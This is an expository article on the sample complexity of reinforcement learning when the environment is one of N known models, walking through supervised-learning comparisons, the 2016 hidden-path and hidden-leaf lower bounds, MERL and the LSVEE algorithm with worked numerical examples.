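# Why reinforcement learning from a finite list of candidate models can need exponentially many samples

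## Learning to act when the environment is one of N known models

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program called the learner acts in an environment it does not fully know, collects rewards, and uses what it has seen to act better. Standard examples are a program that learns a video game from the pixels on the screen and a robot that learns to move from its sensor readings. Researchers have long asked how much experience such a learner needs. *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade, 2003) treats this as a harder counterpart of a classical question about supervised learning, the task of predicting labels from labelled examples.

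In this setting, the learner starts with a list of N complete descriptions of environments, one of which is correct, and only has to find out which. In reinforcement learning, this can take a number of samples proportional to N. Supervised learning with N candidate rules needs a number of examples proportional to the logarithm of N, so a million candidates require only about twice as many examples as a thousand.

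### States, actions and values

At each step the environment is in some *state* and the learner picks one of K *actions*. The action earns a reward and sets the probabilities of the next state. An *episode* ends after H steps, where H is called the *horizon*, and a new one begins. If the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action, the environment is a *Markov decision process*. A *policy* assigns an action to each state, and its *value* is its average total reward per episode. The total reward in an episode here always lies between 0 and 1.

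An example environment has three states (Start, High and Low), two actions (left and right) and a horizon of two steps. Every episode begins in Start.

| State | Action | Reward | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | left | 0 | High with probability 0.8, Low with 0.2 |
| Start | right | 0.1 | High with probability 0.4, Low with 0.6 |
| High | left | 0.7 | end |
| High | right | 0.1 | end |
| Low | left | 0 | end |
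| Low | right | 0.2 | end |

We find the best policy by working backwards. In High the best action is left, worth 0.7, and in Low it is right, worth 0.2. Going left from Start gives no immediate reward but an expected later reward of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60. Going right gives 0.1 immediately and an expected 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40 later, for a total of 0.50. So left is the better first action, even though its immediate reward is lower.

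The figures 0.60 and 0.50 are values of the *optimal action-value function*, written Q*. For a state s and an action a, Q*(s, a) is the expected future reward of taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. The backward calculation applies the *Bellman equation*:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + average of V*(s′) over the next state s′

Here r(s, a) is the average immediate reward. The *optimal value function* V*(s′) is the largest Q*(s′, a′) over the actions a′, and it is zero once the episode has ended. Taking the action with the highest Q* in every state is optimal. A learner can compute Q* from the transition probabilities and rewards alone, so with a list of N models it can work out the best policy for each one before its first episode.

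In a *partially observed* process the learner sees an observation instead of the state. If High and Low looked identical on the screen, the learner would have to choose its second action without knowing which state it was in, and its best plan would be to go left twice, for 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. In general the best action may depend on everything that has happened so far in the episode. Theorists therefore often consider only *reactive* policies, which use only the current observation. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford, 2016) studies a milder difficulty, in which observations such as camera images come from a space too large for the learner to see the same one twice. Each image may be enough to identify the underlying state, but the learner does not know in advance which images go with which state.

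### The list and the task

A *model* is a full description of an environment, meaning its transition probabilities and rewards, and the *model class* is the list of N models. The learner doesn't need a list if the environment has few states. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) states that the best possible guarantee for S states is about S × K × H³/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors, where ε is the permitted error and the reward at each step is at most 1. When the states are images, S is so large that this guarantee is useless. Knowing the list in advance might let the learner avoid visiting every state.

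Instead of whole models, the list may contain candidates for Q* (a *value-function class*) or candidate policies (a *policy class*). *Realizability* is the assumption that the class contains the true object: the true model, the true Q*, or an optimal policy. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, point out that each of these assumptions implies the next. A list of N models that includes the true one yields at most N candidate value functions that include Q*, and these yield at most N candidate policies that include an optimal one.

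The optimal value function Q* does not determine the model. If we change the table so that going left from Start gives a reward of 0.15 and then leads to High or Low with equal probability, the value of going left is 0.15 + 0.45 = 0.60, as before. The two environments therefore have the same Q* but different dynamics. Models carry the most information, so a lower bound is strongest when it holds even for a learner that has them. If a learner given N models still needs many samples, a learner given only the N value functions computed from them must need many too.

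The learner must meet a standard criterion called *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. According to Steier, Valiant introduced it for supervised classification, and Strehl, Li and Littman adapted it to sequential decisions. Given a shortfall ε and a failure probability δ, the learner must output a policy whose value is within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ. The *sample complexity* is the number of samples that suffices for this, whichever environment on the list is the real one. It does not include computation, so the learner may compute for as long as it likes between episodes.

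### Three ways of getting data

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, organise the subject by how the data reach the learner.

*Playing episodes* (online learning) is the most familiar arrangement. The learner picks a policy, runs it for a full episode, and uses what it observes to pick the next policy. It cannot jump directly to a state of its choice. In the three-state example, the only way to learn the reward for the action right in Low is to run episodes until one reaches Low.

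*Querying a simulator* removes that obstacle. The learner can choose any state and action, as often as it likes, and each query returns an independent draw of the next state. A learner with a simulator can imitate a learner without one by chaining H queries into an episode, so a problem that needs exponentially many simulator queries also needs exponentially many episodes, provided H is modest.

With *a fixed dataset* (offline or batch learning), the learner cannot choose what data to collect. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) studies a version in which each record contains a state, an action, the reward and the next state, and the state-action pairs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. If every record from Start has the action "right", no analysis of the dataset can reveal where "left" leads, so theorems about datasets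 come with assumptions about coverage.

### Why supervised learning pays only log N

In supervised learning, the list contains N *hypotheses*, rules that predict a label from an input. The learner draws m labelled examples independently from an unknown distribution and tries to find a hypothesis whose true error, its average error on new examples, is within ε of the lowest on the list. The obvious method is to choose the hypothesis with the lowest error on the sample. This works if every hypothesis's sample error is within ε/2 of its true error. The sample can then make the chosen hypothesis look better by at most ε/2 and the best one look worse by at most ε/2, so their true errors differ by at most ε.

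How many examples does that take? The slides *Learning via Uniform Convergence* derive the answer in two steps. For a single hypothesis with errors between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the sample average misses the true average by more than t:

probability of a miss ≤ 2 exp(−2mt²)

The union bound then covers the whole list, since the probability that at least one of N things goes wrong is at most the sum of their probabilities. That gives 2N exp(−2mt²). Setting t = ε/2 and requiring the result to be at most δ leads to

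m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ)/ε²

which is the form in which the Princeton notes *Lecture 2* state the bound.

For N = 2²⁰ (about a million hypotheses), ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln(41,943,040) ≈ 17.55, and m is about 3,510 examples. Doubling the list adds 139. If some hypothesis on the list makes no errors, fewer examples are enough. Krishnamurthy (2017), in *Lecture 3*, gives ln(N/δ)/ε for that case, or 169 examples with the same numbers. The learner can then discard a hypothesis at its first mistake, and a hypothesis whose error exceeds ε has less than a (1 − ε)ᵐ chance of making no mistakes on m examples.

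The learner needs so few examples because the union bound applies to one shared sample. Given an input and its true label, the learner can check what each of the million hypotheses would have predicted, so every example tests every hypothesis. Mahajan, in *Generalization in RL*, calls this data reuse and names it as the key idea behind the logarithm. Without it, each hypothesis would need its own 3,510 examples, for a total of about 3.7 billion.

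The number of samples needed to learn a probability model from passively collected data also grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates, N. Foster and Rakhlin state this result for maximum likelihood, which chooses the model that gives the data the highest probability. If the true model is among the candidates, the expected squared Hellinger distance (a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions) between the chosen model and the true one shrinks in proportion to (ln N)/m, where m is the number of samples. But this guarantee is an average over the inputs in the data. A reinforcement learner needs to know what would happen under policies it has not tried, and these may lead to states that its data do not contain.

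### What changes when the learner's actions decide what it sees

Suppose a learner plays an episode and receives a total reward of 0.7. The episode tests every policy that would have taken the same actions in the same states, but it may provide no information about a policy that would have chosen a different action at the first step.

Two crude methods are always available. The learner can compute the best policy for each of the N models and try them one at a time, each on its own batch of episodes. With the numbers above, this again takes 3.7 billion episodes. Or it can act at random and reuse the data to evaluate every policy. Any given deterministic policy agrees with H random actions with probability 1/Kᴴ, so only about one in Kᴴ episodes tests it. The number of episodes needed then grows only logarithmically with the number of policies, but exponentially with the horizon H. Kearns, Mansour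 and Ng developed an early version of such reuse in *Approximate planning in large POMDPs via reusable trajectories* (a POMDP is a partially observed Markov decision process) and explicitly linked it to supervised learning theory.

Is there an algorithm whose sample complexity is polynomial in K, H, log N and 1/ε? Krishnamurthy and colleagues asked nearly the same question in 2016, but they also let the number of samples grow with the number of underlying states, though not with the number of distinct observations. Such an algorithm would make very large lists practical, because even for a list of Kᴴ models, log N is only H ln K. They also proved that no such algorithm exists without further assumptions.

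A proof that learning needs exponentially many samples has to cover every possible algorithm, and the failure of a popular one is much weaker evidence. A classical example from Foster and Rakhlin, the combination lock, shows why. The lock is a chain of H positions with two actions at each. One action advances and the other ends the attempt, and only a complete run earns a reward. Random play succeeds on average once in 2ᴴ episodes, which for H = 20 is about once in a million. Yet a learner that can see its position and remembers which actions failed needs at most H + 1 episodes, because every failed attempt reveals the wrong action at one more position.

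To prove that no algorithm can succeed with few samples, one shows that the data any algorithm could collect from them would look nearly the same under several models. The usual measure of the difference between two models is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* of one from the other. It is the average, over outcomes drawn from the first model, of the logarithm of the outcome's probability under the first model divided by its probability under the second. The divergence adds up over independent samples, so it measures how quickly data distinguish the models. While the total is small, no test can reliably identify the true model.

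The divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads with probability 0.6 is at most 0.1²/0.25 = 0.04 per toss. Chen and colleagues' bound for two-way tests then implies that a test needs more than 40 tosses to keep its error probability below 5 per cent under both coins. Halving the gap between the coins roughly quadruples the required number of tosses, which is why these bounds contain the factor 1/ε².

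In the three-state environment, how much the learner finds out depends on which action it takes first. Let the list contain N = 2 models: the original table, and a copy in which going left from Start leads to High with probability 0.4 instead of 0.8. In the copy, left is worth 0.40 and right is still worth 0.50, so the best first action changes from left to right. If the original table is the true model, an episode that begins with left contributes a divergence of about 0.33, and about a dozen such episodes are usually enough to identify the true model. An episode that begins with right contributes zero, because the two models agree on everything that can happen after it, so no number of these episodes can help the learner tell the models apart.

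## The hidden path: the 2016 lower bound

In the two-model list at the end of the last section, one first action could never help the learner tell the models apart. In the appendix to their 2016 paper, Krishnamurthy and colleagues build a list of Kᴴ models for which almost all behaviour is similarly uninformative. Each model differs from pure noise on a single sequence of H actions, and the learner has to find that sequence.

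### A good state and a bad state that look alike

The environment has a good state and a bad state at each step, and every episode starts in the good state of step 1. In a good state, exactly one of the K actions is correct and leads to the next good state, while the others lead to the next bad state. From a bad state, every action leads to the next bad state, so after one mistake the agent stays in bad states for the rest of the episode. The H correct actions form the *secret path*. The good and bad states of a step produce the same observation, which shows only the step number.

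All rewards are zero until the last action. The final reward is either 0 or 1. It is 1 with probability 1/2 + ε if the learner has followed the whole secret path, and with probability 1/2 otherwise. These two Bernoulli distributions are usually written Ber(1/2 + ε) and Ber(1/2).

Let K = 2, H = 3 and ε = 0.1, call the actions left and right, and let the secret path be left, right, left. The learner sees a 1 on the screen and goes left, which brings it to the good state of step 2. The screen now shows a 2, as it would have if the learner had gone right and landed in the bad state. Going left again is a mistake, but the screen shows a 3 either way, and whatever the learner does next, its reward is the toss of a fair coin. Of the eight action sequences, the secret path has an average reward of 0.6 and the other seven average 0.5. Even left, left, left, which matches the secret path in two places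 out of three, averages 0.5, so the learner cannot improve a guess one action at a time.

Any of the eight sequences could be the secret, so the list has eight models with six states each. In general, the list has N = Kᴴ models, each with 2H states and deterministic transitions.

This construction has the same chain of correct actions as the combination lock in the previous section, but the learner no longer sees where an attempt fails, or even whether it failed.

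### Each episode is one pull of a slot machine

A *multi-armed bandit* is a decision problem with a single state. The learner repeatedly picks one of several actions, called arms, and receives a random reward that depends on the arm. The hidden-path environment is effectively a bandit with Kᴴ arms, one for each sequence of H actions. The learner could have predicted every observation it receives during an episode, and the intermediate rewards are always zero, so it has nothing to react to before the episode ends. Its only feedback is a coin toss at the end, and one sequence has a slightly better coin than the others.

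A wrong sequence falls short of the best value by exactly ε. If success means a shortfall strictly below ε, a learner that outputs a deterministic policy succeeds only if that policy follows the secret path. Doubling the gap between the coins to 2ε extends the argument to policies that randomise and to a success condition that allows a shortfall of exactly ε, and it weakens the bound by only a factor of four. The problem therefore reduces to counting the tosses needed to find the one biased coin among N.

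### The proof

Krishnamurthy and colleagues adapt an argument that Auer and colleagues used for bandits. They suppose that an adversary draws the secret path uniformly at random from the N possibilities, and show that the learner's average probability of success over this draw is low. For at least one path, the learner's probability of success must then be no higher than this average.

Proving the bound for deterministic learners is enough. A randomised learner can draw all its random bits before the first episode and then behave deterministically, so a bound that holds for every outcome of those draws also holds on average. A deterministic learner's choices depend only on the string of zeros and ones it has received so far.

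The proof relies on an extra all-noise environment, not on the list, in which all N paths lead to a fair coin. Let P₀ denote probabilities in the all-noise environment and Pᵢ denote probabilities when the secret is path i. Let nᵢ be how many of the T episodes the learner spends playing path i, and let E₀[nᵢ] be its average in the all-noise environment.

The first step compares how often the learner names path i in the two environments. *Pinsker's inequality* states that two distributions can differ in the probability they give to any event by at most the square root of half their Kullback-Leibler divergence. Applied to the event that the learner's final answer is i, it gives

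Pᵢ(answer is i) ≤ P₀(answer is i) + √(D/2)

where D is the divergence between the records of T rewards in the all-noise environment and in environment i.

The *chain rule* for the divergence then splits D into a sum over episodes. Each term is the divergence between the two possible distributions of that episode's reward, given everything that came before, averaged over the all-noise environment. If the learner plays a path other than i, the reward is a fair coin in both environments and the term is zero. If it plays path i, the term compares a fair coin with a coin of bias 1/2 + ε:

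½ ln[(1/2)/(1/2 + ε)] + ½ ln[(1/2)/(1/2 − ε)] = −½ ln(1 − 4ε²)

For ε up to √(1/8), about 0.35, this is at most 4ε². For ε = 0.1 that is the 0.04 per toss from the previous section. So D is at most 4ε² times E₀[nᵢ], and

Pᵢ(answer is i) ≤ P₀(answer is i) + ε√(2E₀[nᵢ])

The all-noise environment is useful because nothing in it depends on the hidden path. In environment i, a learner may play path i very often once the rewards there start to look promising, but the bound depends only on how often it would play path i in the all-noise environment.

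The last step averages this inequality over the N secrets. The probabilities P₀(answer is i) add up to at most 1, because the learner gives one answer, so their average is at most 1/N. The counts nᵢ add up to T, because the learner plays one path per episode, so their average is T/N. An average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average, which leaves

average probability of success ≤ 1/N + ε√(2T/N)

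If T is at most N/(72ε²), the second term is at most 1/6. The first is at most 1/2 because there are at least two paths. The learner therefore succeeds with probability at most 2/3, and fails for some secret with probability at least 1/3. The printed theorem has 70 instead of 72, which is slightly stronger than the derivation supports.

The argument holds however the learner divides its episodes among the paths. The learner may spread them evenly, drop paths that start badly, or return to paths that start well. The episode counts still add up to T, so if T is comparable to N, most paths get at most a few episodes.

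Foster and Rakhlin prove a related bound in which the comparison environment is itself on the list. In that environment, the first arm is better than the rest by a small gap, so a learner loses reward if it plays the first arm less than half the time. If it plays the first arm more than that, it must play some other arm rarely, and Foster and Rakhlin then switch to the model in which the least-played arm is the best. They bound *regret*, the total reward the learner gives up over T rounds compared with always playing the best arm. Up to a constant factor, the regret is at least √(NT) once T exceeds N.

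### Twenty steps with two actions

For K = 2, H = 20 and ε = 0.1, the list has N = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 models, and the lower bound N/(72ε²) is about 1.46 million episodes. The natural logarithm of N is only 13.9. The supervised learner in the previous section, with a list of the same length and the same ε, needed 3,510 examples to succeed with probability 0.95.

The learner needs many more than 1.46 million episodes. That figure is low because the constant 72 has to work for lists as short as two. With a million paths the term 1/N is negligible, and the inequality limits the probability of success after 1.46 million episodes to about 1/6. For a success probability of 0.95, ε√(2T/N) must be at least about 0.95, which requires at least 47 million episodes.

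With 1.46 million episodes in an environment of pure noise, the learner plays each path 1.4 times on average. That is too few, because even a learner that knew which coin to test would need to toss it more than 40 times.

Each extra step doubles the bound and adds only 0.69 to ln N. At H = 30 the bound is about 1.49 billion episodes, and ln N is 20.8. The dependence on ε is the same as in supervised learning.

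### Propositions 1 and 2

Krishnamurthy and colleagues state two versions of the result, each for a different kind of list. Both concern *layered* processes, in which each state belongs to one step of the episode, and hold for any H, any K ≥ 2 and any ε between 0 and √(1/8).

*Proposition 1 (a class of policies).* For every algorithm there exist a layered partially observed process with horizon H, K actions and 2H states in total, a class of Kᴴ reactive policies, and a constant c > 0 such that the following holds. After any number T ≤ cKᴴ/ε² of episodes, the algorithm has probability at most 2/3 of outputting a policy whose value is greater than the best value in the class minus ε.

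*Proposition 2 (a class of value functions).* For every algorithm there exist a process of the same kind, a class of Kᴴ predictors that contains Q*, and a constant c > 0 such that, for any T ≤ cKᴴ/ε², the algorithm has probability at most 2/3 of outputting a policy whose value is less than ε below the optimal value.

The proof above shows that c = 1/72 works in both cases, whatever K, H and ε are.

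For Proposition 1, the policy class contains every way of assigning one of K actions to each of the H observations. Each policy is a fixed sequence of actions and is optimal for exactly one model on the list. Its value is 1/2 + ε in that model and 1/2 in all the others.

For Proposition 2, each path p has its own predictor. It takes the actions so far, including the one the learner is considering, and returns 1/2 + ε if they are the beginning of p and 1/2 otherwise. When p is the secret path, this predictor is Q*, because the learner can still earn 1/2 + ε until it leaves p and only 1/2 afterward.

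These predictors need the whole history of actions, not just the current observation. In the three-step example, going right at step 2 is worth 0.6 if the learner began with left and 0.5 if it began with right, although the screen shows a 2 in both cases. The algorithm in the same 2016 paper requires Q* to depend only on the current observation and the action, which excludes this family.

Neither random transitions nor unfamiliar observations make this construction hard, because its transitions are deterministic and it has only H different observations. With H = 20 the environment has 40 states, and a learner that could see them would face little more than a noisy combination lock. The bound therefore rules out any general guarantee that is polynomial in K, H, log N and the number of underlying states, unless a further assumption connects the learner's observations to the values of its actions.

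### The same bound when every state is visible

A small change to the construction makes every state visible and leaves the proof intact. Hidden states therefore don't explain the result, even though partially observed problems were already known to be hard. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, mention earlier exponential bounds for such problems by Even-Dar and colleagues.

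The state is now the learner's own record of past actions. The learner always had this record, so showing it on the screen adds no information. The environment becomes a Markov decision process shaped like a tree. The learner starts at the root, each action selects one of K branches, and after H actions the learner has reached one of Kᴴ leaves. *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2016) presents the bound in this form as Proposition 6. Every leaf gives a reward drawn from Ber(1/2) except one, which gives a reward drawn from Ber(1/2 + ε). Each choice of the better leaf defines a different model, so there are Kᴴ models. The hidden path is replaced by a *hidden leaf*, but the numbers are the same as in Proposition 2: a class of Kᴴ value functions that contains Q*, and a success probability of at most 2/3 for T up to a constant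 times Kᴴ/ε².

With K = 2 and H = 3, the tree has one state at the first step, two at the second and four at the third, and the last action leads from these four to eight leaves. The learner knows in advance which action leads where, and it always knows which state it is in. It also knows that seven leaves each have a mean reward of 0.5 and one has a mean reward of 0.6, but it doesn't know which leaf has the higher mean.

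Q* is now a function of the current state and action, and the optimal policy is reactive, but there are more states. The table compares the two hard families with the combination lock for K = 2 and H = 20. For the hard families, ε is 0.1, and an algorithm that runs fewer episodes than the last column lists succeeds with probability at most 2/3.

| Environment | States | What the learner observes | Episodes needed |
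|---|---|---|---|
| Combination lock, no noise | 22 | its position | at most 21 |
| Hidden path | 40 | the step number | more than 1.46 million |
| Hidden leaf | 1,048,575 | the full state | more than 1.46 million |

The hidden leaf is consistent with the classical guarantee for environments with few states. That guarantee grows in proportion to the number of states S, and here S is about a million. In their version of the theorem, Foster and Rakhlin give, for any S and H, a class of models with S states, two actions and log N = log S for which every algorithm has regret of at least √(min{S, 2ᴴ} × T), up to a constant factor, or of order T if that is smaller. With a million states and 20 steps, a learner loses a constant fraction of the reward at stake during roughly its first million episodes. They interpret the result as showing that the difficulty scales with the smallest of S, N and 2ᴴ.

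A simulator does not reduce the number of tosses the learner needs either. The transitions are known, so the only useful queries are draws from the leaves, and each is again a pull of an N-armed bandit. The simulator only saves the learner the H − 1 uninformative steps before each toss. Chen and Jiang later used the same tree to prove a bound for fixed datasets.

The lower bound still holds under a common extra assumption called *Bellman completeness*, which requires that applying the Bellman update to any function in the class gives another function in the class. The hidden-leaf family meets this condition if the class lists its functions separately for each step. Take the candidate function for path p at step h + 1, which equals 1/2 + ε along p and 1/2 elsewhere. Since there is no reward before the end, the update at step h passes these numbers one level up the tree, which gives the candidate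 function for p at step h. At the last step, the update returns the true average rewards of the leaves, which are on the list by realizability. *Bilinear Classes* (2021) uses the binary tree with 2ᴴ − 1 states to prove a stronger result, that the number of samples can still be exponential in H when the class is Bellman complete and its functions are linear in features of bounded length. The features can be uninformative because nothing limits how many independent directions they occupy.

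### Why the full list of models does not help

In the hidden-leaf family, the learner gains nothing by working out every model's best policy in advance, because the N models have identical transitions and are mirror images of one another. Jiang and colleagues note that the class provides no information beyond the fact that the true environment belongs to the family.

The average rewards form a square table with one row per model and one column per path. For ε = 0.1, the table has 0.6 on the diagonal and 0.5 everywhere else. Each episode plays one path and so tests every model's prediction in that column. One model predicts 0.6 there and the other N − 1 all predict 0.5, so the outcome cannot distinguish those N − 1 models from each other. This blocks the data reuse behind the log N of supervised learning.

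Searching a list takes few episodes when each observation splits it into large parts. If an episode revealed whether the third action was correct, it would eliminate half of the million models, and 20 such observations, one for each step, would identify the secret. The visible combination lock gives this kind of feedback. In the hidden-leaf family, each episode only distinguishes one model from the other 1,048,575.

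Noise slows the search but does not cause the problem. Foster and Rakhlin give an example with N arms in which the best arm always pays 1 and the others always pay 1/2. One pull is enough to test an arm, but a pull that pays 1/2 rules out only that arm. If the best arm is chosen at random from 2²⁰ arms, a learner needs about 524,000 pulls on average to find it. Identifying the best arm takes 20 bits of information, and the first pull provides about 0.00002 of a bit. The noisy coins in the 2016 construction multiply the number of samples needed by a further factor of order 1/ε².

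Foster and Rakhlin's simple bandit example has as many actions as models. A learner has to try each of its basic actions, and a guarantee that grows with the number of actions K would allow enough samples for that. The tree's N alternatives are sequences of actions, so it needs only two actions per step. The tree therefore rules out guarantees that are polynomial in K, which the bandit example does not.

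### Trying every model

If the learner can start new episodes at will, no other list of N models can be much worse than this one. The learner can always use the crude method of the previous section, which tries each model's best policy on a separate batch of episodes.

The true model is on the list, so one of these policies is optimal, and the supervised calculation gives the size of each batch. The total is

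2N ln(2N/δ)/ε²

or N log N/ε² up to constants. For N = 2²⁰, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 these are the 3.7 billion episodes of the previous section. The method uses only the total reward of each episode and makes no assumption about how the models work. They may be partially observed, have infinitely many states, or depend on the entire history of the episode.

A lemma of Jiang and colleagues shows where the extra factor N comes from. Their algorithm first estimates what each of N candidate value functions predicts for the start of an episode. One shared batch of 32 ln(2N/δ)/ε² episodes, or about 56,000 with the numbers above, is enough for this because the learner can feed the same initial observations to all N functions. But to find out whether a policy earns what its value function predicts, the learner has to run that policy.

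The lower bound for the same numbers is 47 million episodes, so trying every model takes about 78 times as many. This ratio comes from constants and the factor ln(2N/δ). Both episode counts exceed the 3,510 examples of supervised learning by a much larger factor.

Other brute-force methods do no better on the hard family. Playing at random and reweighting the data takes about Kᴴ log N/ε² episodes, which is better than trying every model if the list is longer than Kᴴ. Exploring the environment state by state takes a number of episodes proportional to S. In the hidden-leaf family, N equals Kᴴ and S is of the same order for fixed K, so all three methods need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with H.

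### N arbitrary environments without fresh starts

Trying models one at a time works only if the learner can start again. If it has a single unbroken stream of experience, testing a bad policy may permanently reduce the rewards it can get. Lattimore and colleagues studied this harsher setting three years before the hidden-path construction. Their learner is given N candidate environments, one of which is the true one, and each may depend in any way on the whole history of actions, observations and rewards. They use a *discount factor* γ instead of a horizon H. It multiplies a reward t steps in the future by γᵗ, so rewards matter over roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps.

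Their sample complexity is the number of time-steps at which the learner's policy is more than ε worse than optimal, judged from the history it has reached, whereas this section counts episodes. With probability at least 1 − δ, this number must stay below the bound, however long the learner runs. Because the comparison starts from the current history, the learner is not penalized for past irreversible errors. Once it has fallen into a trap where every action is worthless, it counts as optimal, since no policy could do better from there.

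Their algorithm, Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning (MERL), keeps a list of models that are still plausible. At each moment, it searches the optimal policies of these models for the one whose expected reward two surviving models disagree about most. If the two predictions differ by no more than ε/4, every surviving model predicts the reward of every policy under consideration almost accurately, and MERL takes an action that is optimal for the first model on the list. If they differ by more, MERL follows the disputed policy for d steps, where d is the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) times a logarithmic factor, and compares the reward it collects with the two predictions.

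After such a test, at least one of the two predictions must be wrong by a noticeable amount, but a single noisy outcome does not reveal which. MERL therefore keeps running totals, adding up predicted minus actual reward for the more optimistic model and actual minus predicted reward for the more pessimistic one. The true model's total does not tend to rise, because its errors average out to zero. MERL removes a model from the list when its total grows beyond what chance would explain. It tests models only on rewards and does not estimate transition probabilities, because in an environment that depends on the whole history, no situation occurs twice.

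Lattimore and colleagues prove that the number of suboptimal time-steps is at most of order

N/(ε²(1 − γ)³) × log²(N/(δε(1 − γ)))

up to smaller logarithmic factors. As a function of the length of the list this is N log² N. Each test yields evidence about just two models, so a bound that grows with N is what one would expect. On a hidden-leaf list, MERL would in effect try the leaves one after another. An earlier result by Diuk and colleagues, for the related task of finding the best of N predictors, had a bound of order N log N.

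They also give a lower bound that matches except for logarithmic factors. It uses an environment with four states and N actions, one of which is slightly more likely than the rest to lead to reward. Known results on bandits imply that no algorithm can guarantee fewer than about N log(1/δ)/(ε²(1 − γ)³) suboptimal steps. So by 2013 the linear dependence on N was known to be unavoidable for general lists. But this example has K = N, like the simple bandit, so it doesn't rule out a guarantee that is polynomial in K and log N. The hidden path ruled out such a guarantee in 2016, with as few as two actions.

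The upper bound extends to some infinite lists if N is replaced by the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover the list. The distance between two environments is the largest difference between a policy's values in the two, over all policies and histories. There is no finite bound for the list of all possible environments.

Lattimore and colleagues also point out that N can be a very poor guide to how many samples are needed. If the list is a natural covering of all Markov decision processes with S states, its size is exponential in S, and so is their bound. But the number of samples actually needed grows at most quadratically in S, because learning about the transitions from a single state rules out a large share of the models at once.

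## Few hidden states: the 2016 algorithm and what followed

If the environment has few states, few samples can be enough even when the list of models is exponentially long. The main theorem of the 2016 paper extends this to environments where the learner never sees the states.

For example, a robot might move among five rooms and receive only camera images, never the same one twice. It has K = 2 actions and episodes of H = 20 steps. Each step has M = 5 possible hidden states, which makes 100 over the episode if each step's states are counted separately. Krishnamurthy and colleagues wanted a polynomial bound that could grow with M but not with the number of possible images.

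### The three assumptions and the hidden path

The learner has a list of N functions. Each function f takes an observation x and an action a and predicts the future reward f(x, a). The algorithm relies on three assumptions:

1. Q* depends only on the current observation and the action. If two hidden states can produce the same observation, each action must have the same optimal value in both.
2. Q* is on the list.
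3. Transitions are deterministic. Every episode starts in the same hidden state, and an action taken in a given hidden state always leads to the same next one. Observations and rewards may still be random.

The robot meets assumption 1 if no image could have come from two different rooms.

The original hidden path violates only assumption 1, because its good and bad states look alike but give the correct action different values.

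The tree version satisfies all three assumptions, since the learner sees its full state. It still needs exponentially many episodes because M grows exponentially with H, and a bound that is polynomial in M allows this. With K = 2 and H = 20, the last step alone has 524,288 states.

### How LSVEE searches the list

The 2016 algorithm, Least Squares Value Elimination by Exploration (LSVEE), discards functions from the list until it finds one whose policy is good enough. It works with *paths*, which are sequences of actions from the start. Because transitions are deterministic, replaying a path always leads to the same hidden state and produces a fresh observation there.

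The basic tool is the *consensus test*. The learner replays a path many times and records the observations at its end. For each remaining function f, it finds the maximum of f(x, a) over actions a at each observation x, then averages these maxima to get the value that f predicts for the state. The learner uses the same batch of episodes for all N functions, so the batch size grows only with log N. The test passes if all the predictions nearly agree. Since Q* is among the functions, the predictions must then be close to the true optimal value, so the learner can estimate that value without exploring beyond the state.

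These tests guide a *depth-first search*. From the start state, the learner tests each of the K paths that are one action longer. If the functions disagree on a path, it moves to the end of that path and repeats the procedure there; otherwise it goes no further along it. The learner returns to the state itself and eliminates functions only after it knows the values of all K successors. It therefore learns about late states before early ones, starting from the last step, where every successor is worth zero because nothing follows.

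For the *elimination step* at the end of a path p, the learner replays p, takes a random action a, and records the observation x and the reward r. After many repetitions it gives each remaining function the score

average of (f(x, a) − r − V_f(p, a))²

where V_f(p, a) is the value that f predicts for the successor, as estimated in the consensus test. By the Bellman equation, Q*(x, a) is the average reward plus the successor's optimal value, so the score of Q* is close to the lowest possible. The learner discards every function that scores clearly worse than the best one. The earlier consensus at the successors is important here, because each function's target includes that function's own prediction. If the targets differed widely, a wrong function might get a low score merely because its target was less noisy.

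All the remaining functions are close to Q* on observations from this state, so they give it nearly the same value, and their policies choose good actions in it.

If the search reaches the same hidden state by another path, the observations there have the same distribution as before, so the functions still agree and the learner goes no further. Each hidden state can therefore trigger learning at most once during the search, and there are at most MH hidden states. The robot needs at most MH = 100 elimination steps and MKH = 200 consensus tests, although there are 1,048,576 paths of length 20. It never finds out which room it is in, and it does not need to tell two rooms apart if learning about one already produces consensus on the other.

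On the hidden-leaf tree, consensus tests save little work. At a new node, the functions whose secret path runs through it predict 0.6 and the others predict 0.5, so the search enters one branch after another until it finds the better leaf.

### Exploration on demand

After the search, all remaining functions give the start state the same value, so the learner knows the best achievable reward, V*, but may not know how to earn it. For example, in a state that the search skipped, every function may predict a value of 0.6, but half may assign that value to going left and half to going right.

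LSVEE therefore picks any remaining function and runs its policy. With M = 5, H = 20, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this trial takes about 32,000 episodes. If the average reward is within ε/2 of the estimate of V*, the learner outputs the policy. Otherwise it uses the following inequality, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove for every remaining policy:

shortfall ≤ ε/8 + probability of visiting a state where no elimination has taken place

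A policy with a large shortfall must often visit such states. The learner takes about 750 of the paths the policy just followed and runs the search procedure from every intermediate point on them. With high probability, this covers at least one new hidden state. After at most MH failed trials, no new states remain, so the learner must have found a good policy.

### The bound and where it overtakes brute force

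The number of episodes is at most of order

M H⁶ K²/ε³ × log(N/δ) × log(1/δ)

up to further logarithmic factors. Most of the cost comes from exploration on demand. There are up to MH trials, each produces about 1/ε paths with H intermediate points, and each point requires K consensus tests. The tests must be accurate to about ε/(H²√K) so that errors do not build up over the episode, which takes about H⁴K/ε² episodes per test. The product of these factors is MH⁶K²/ε³.

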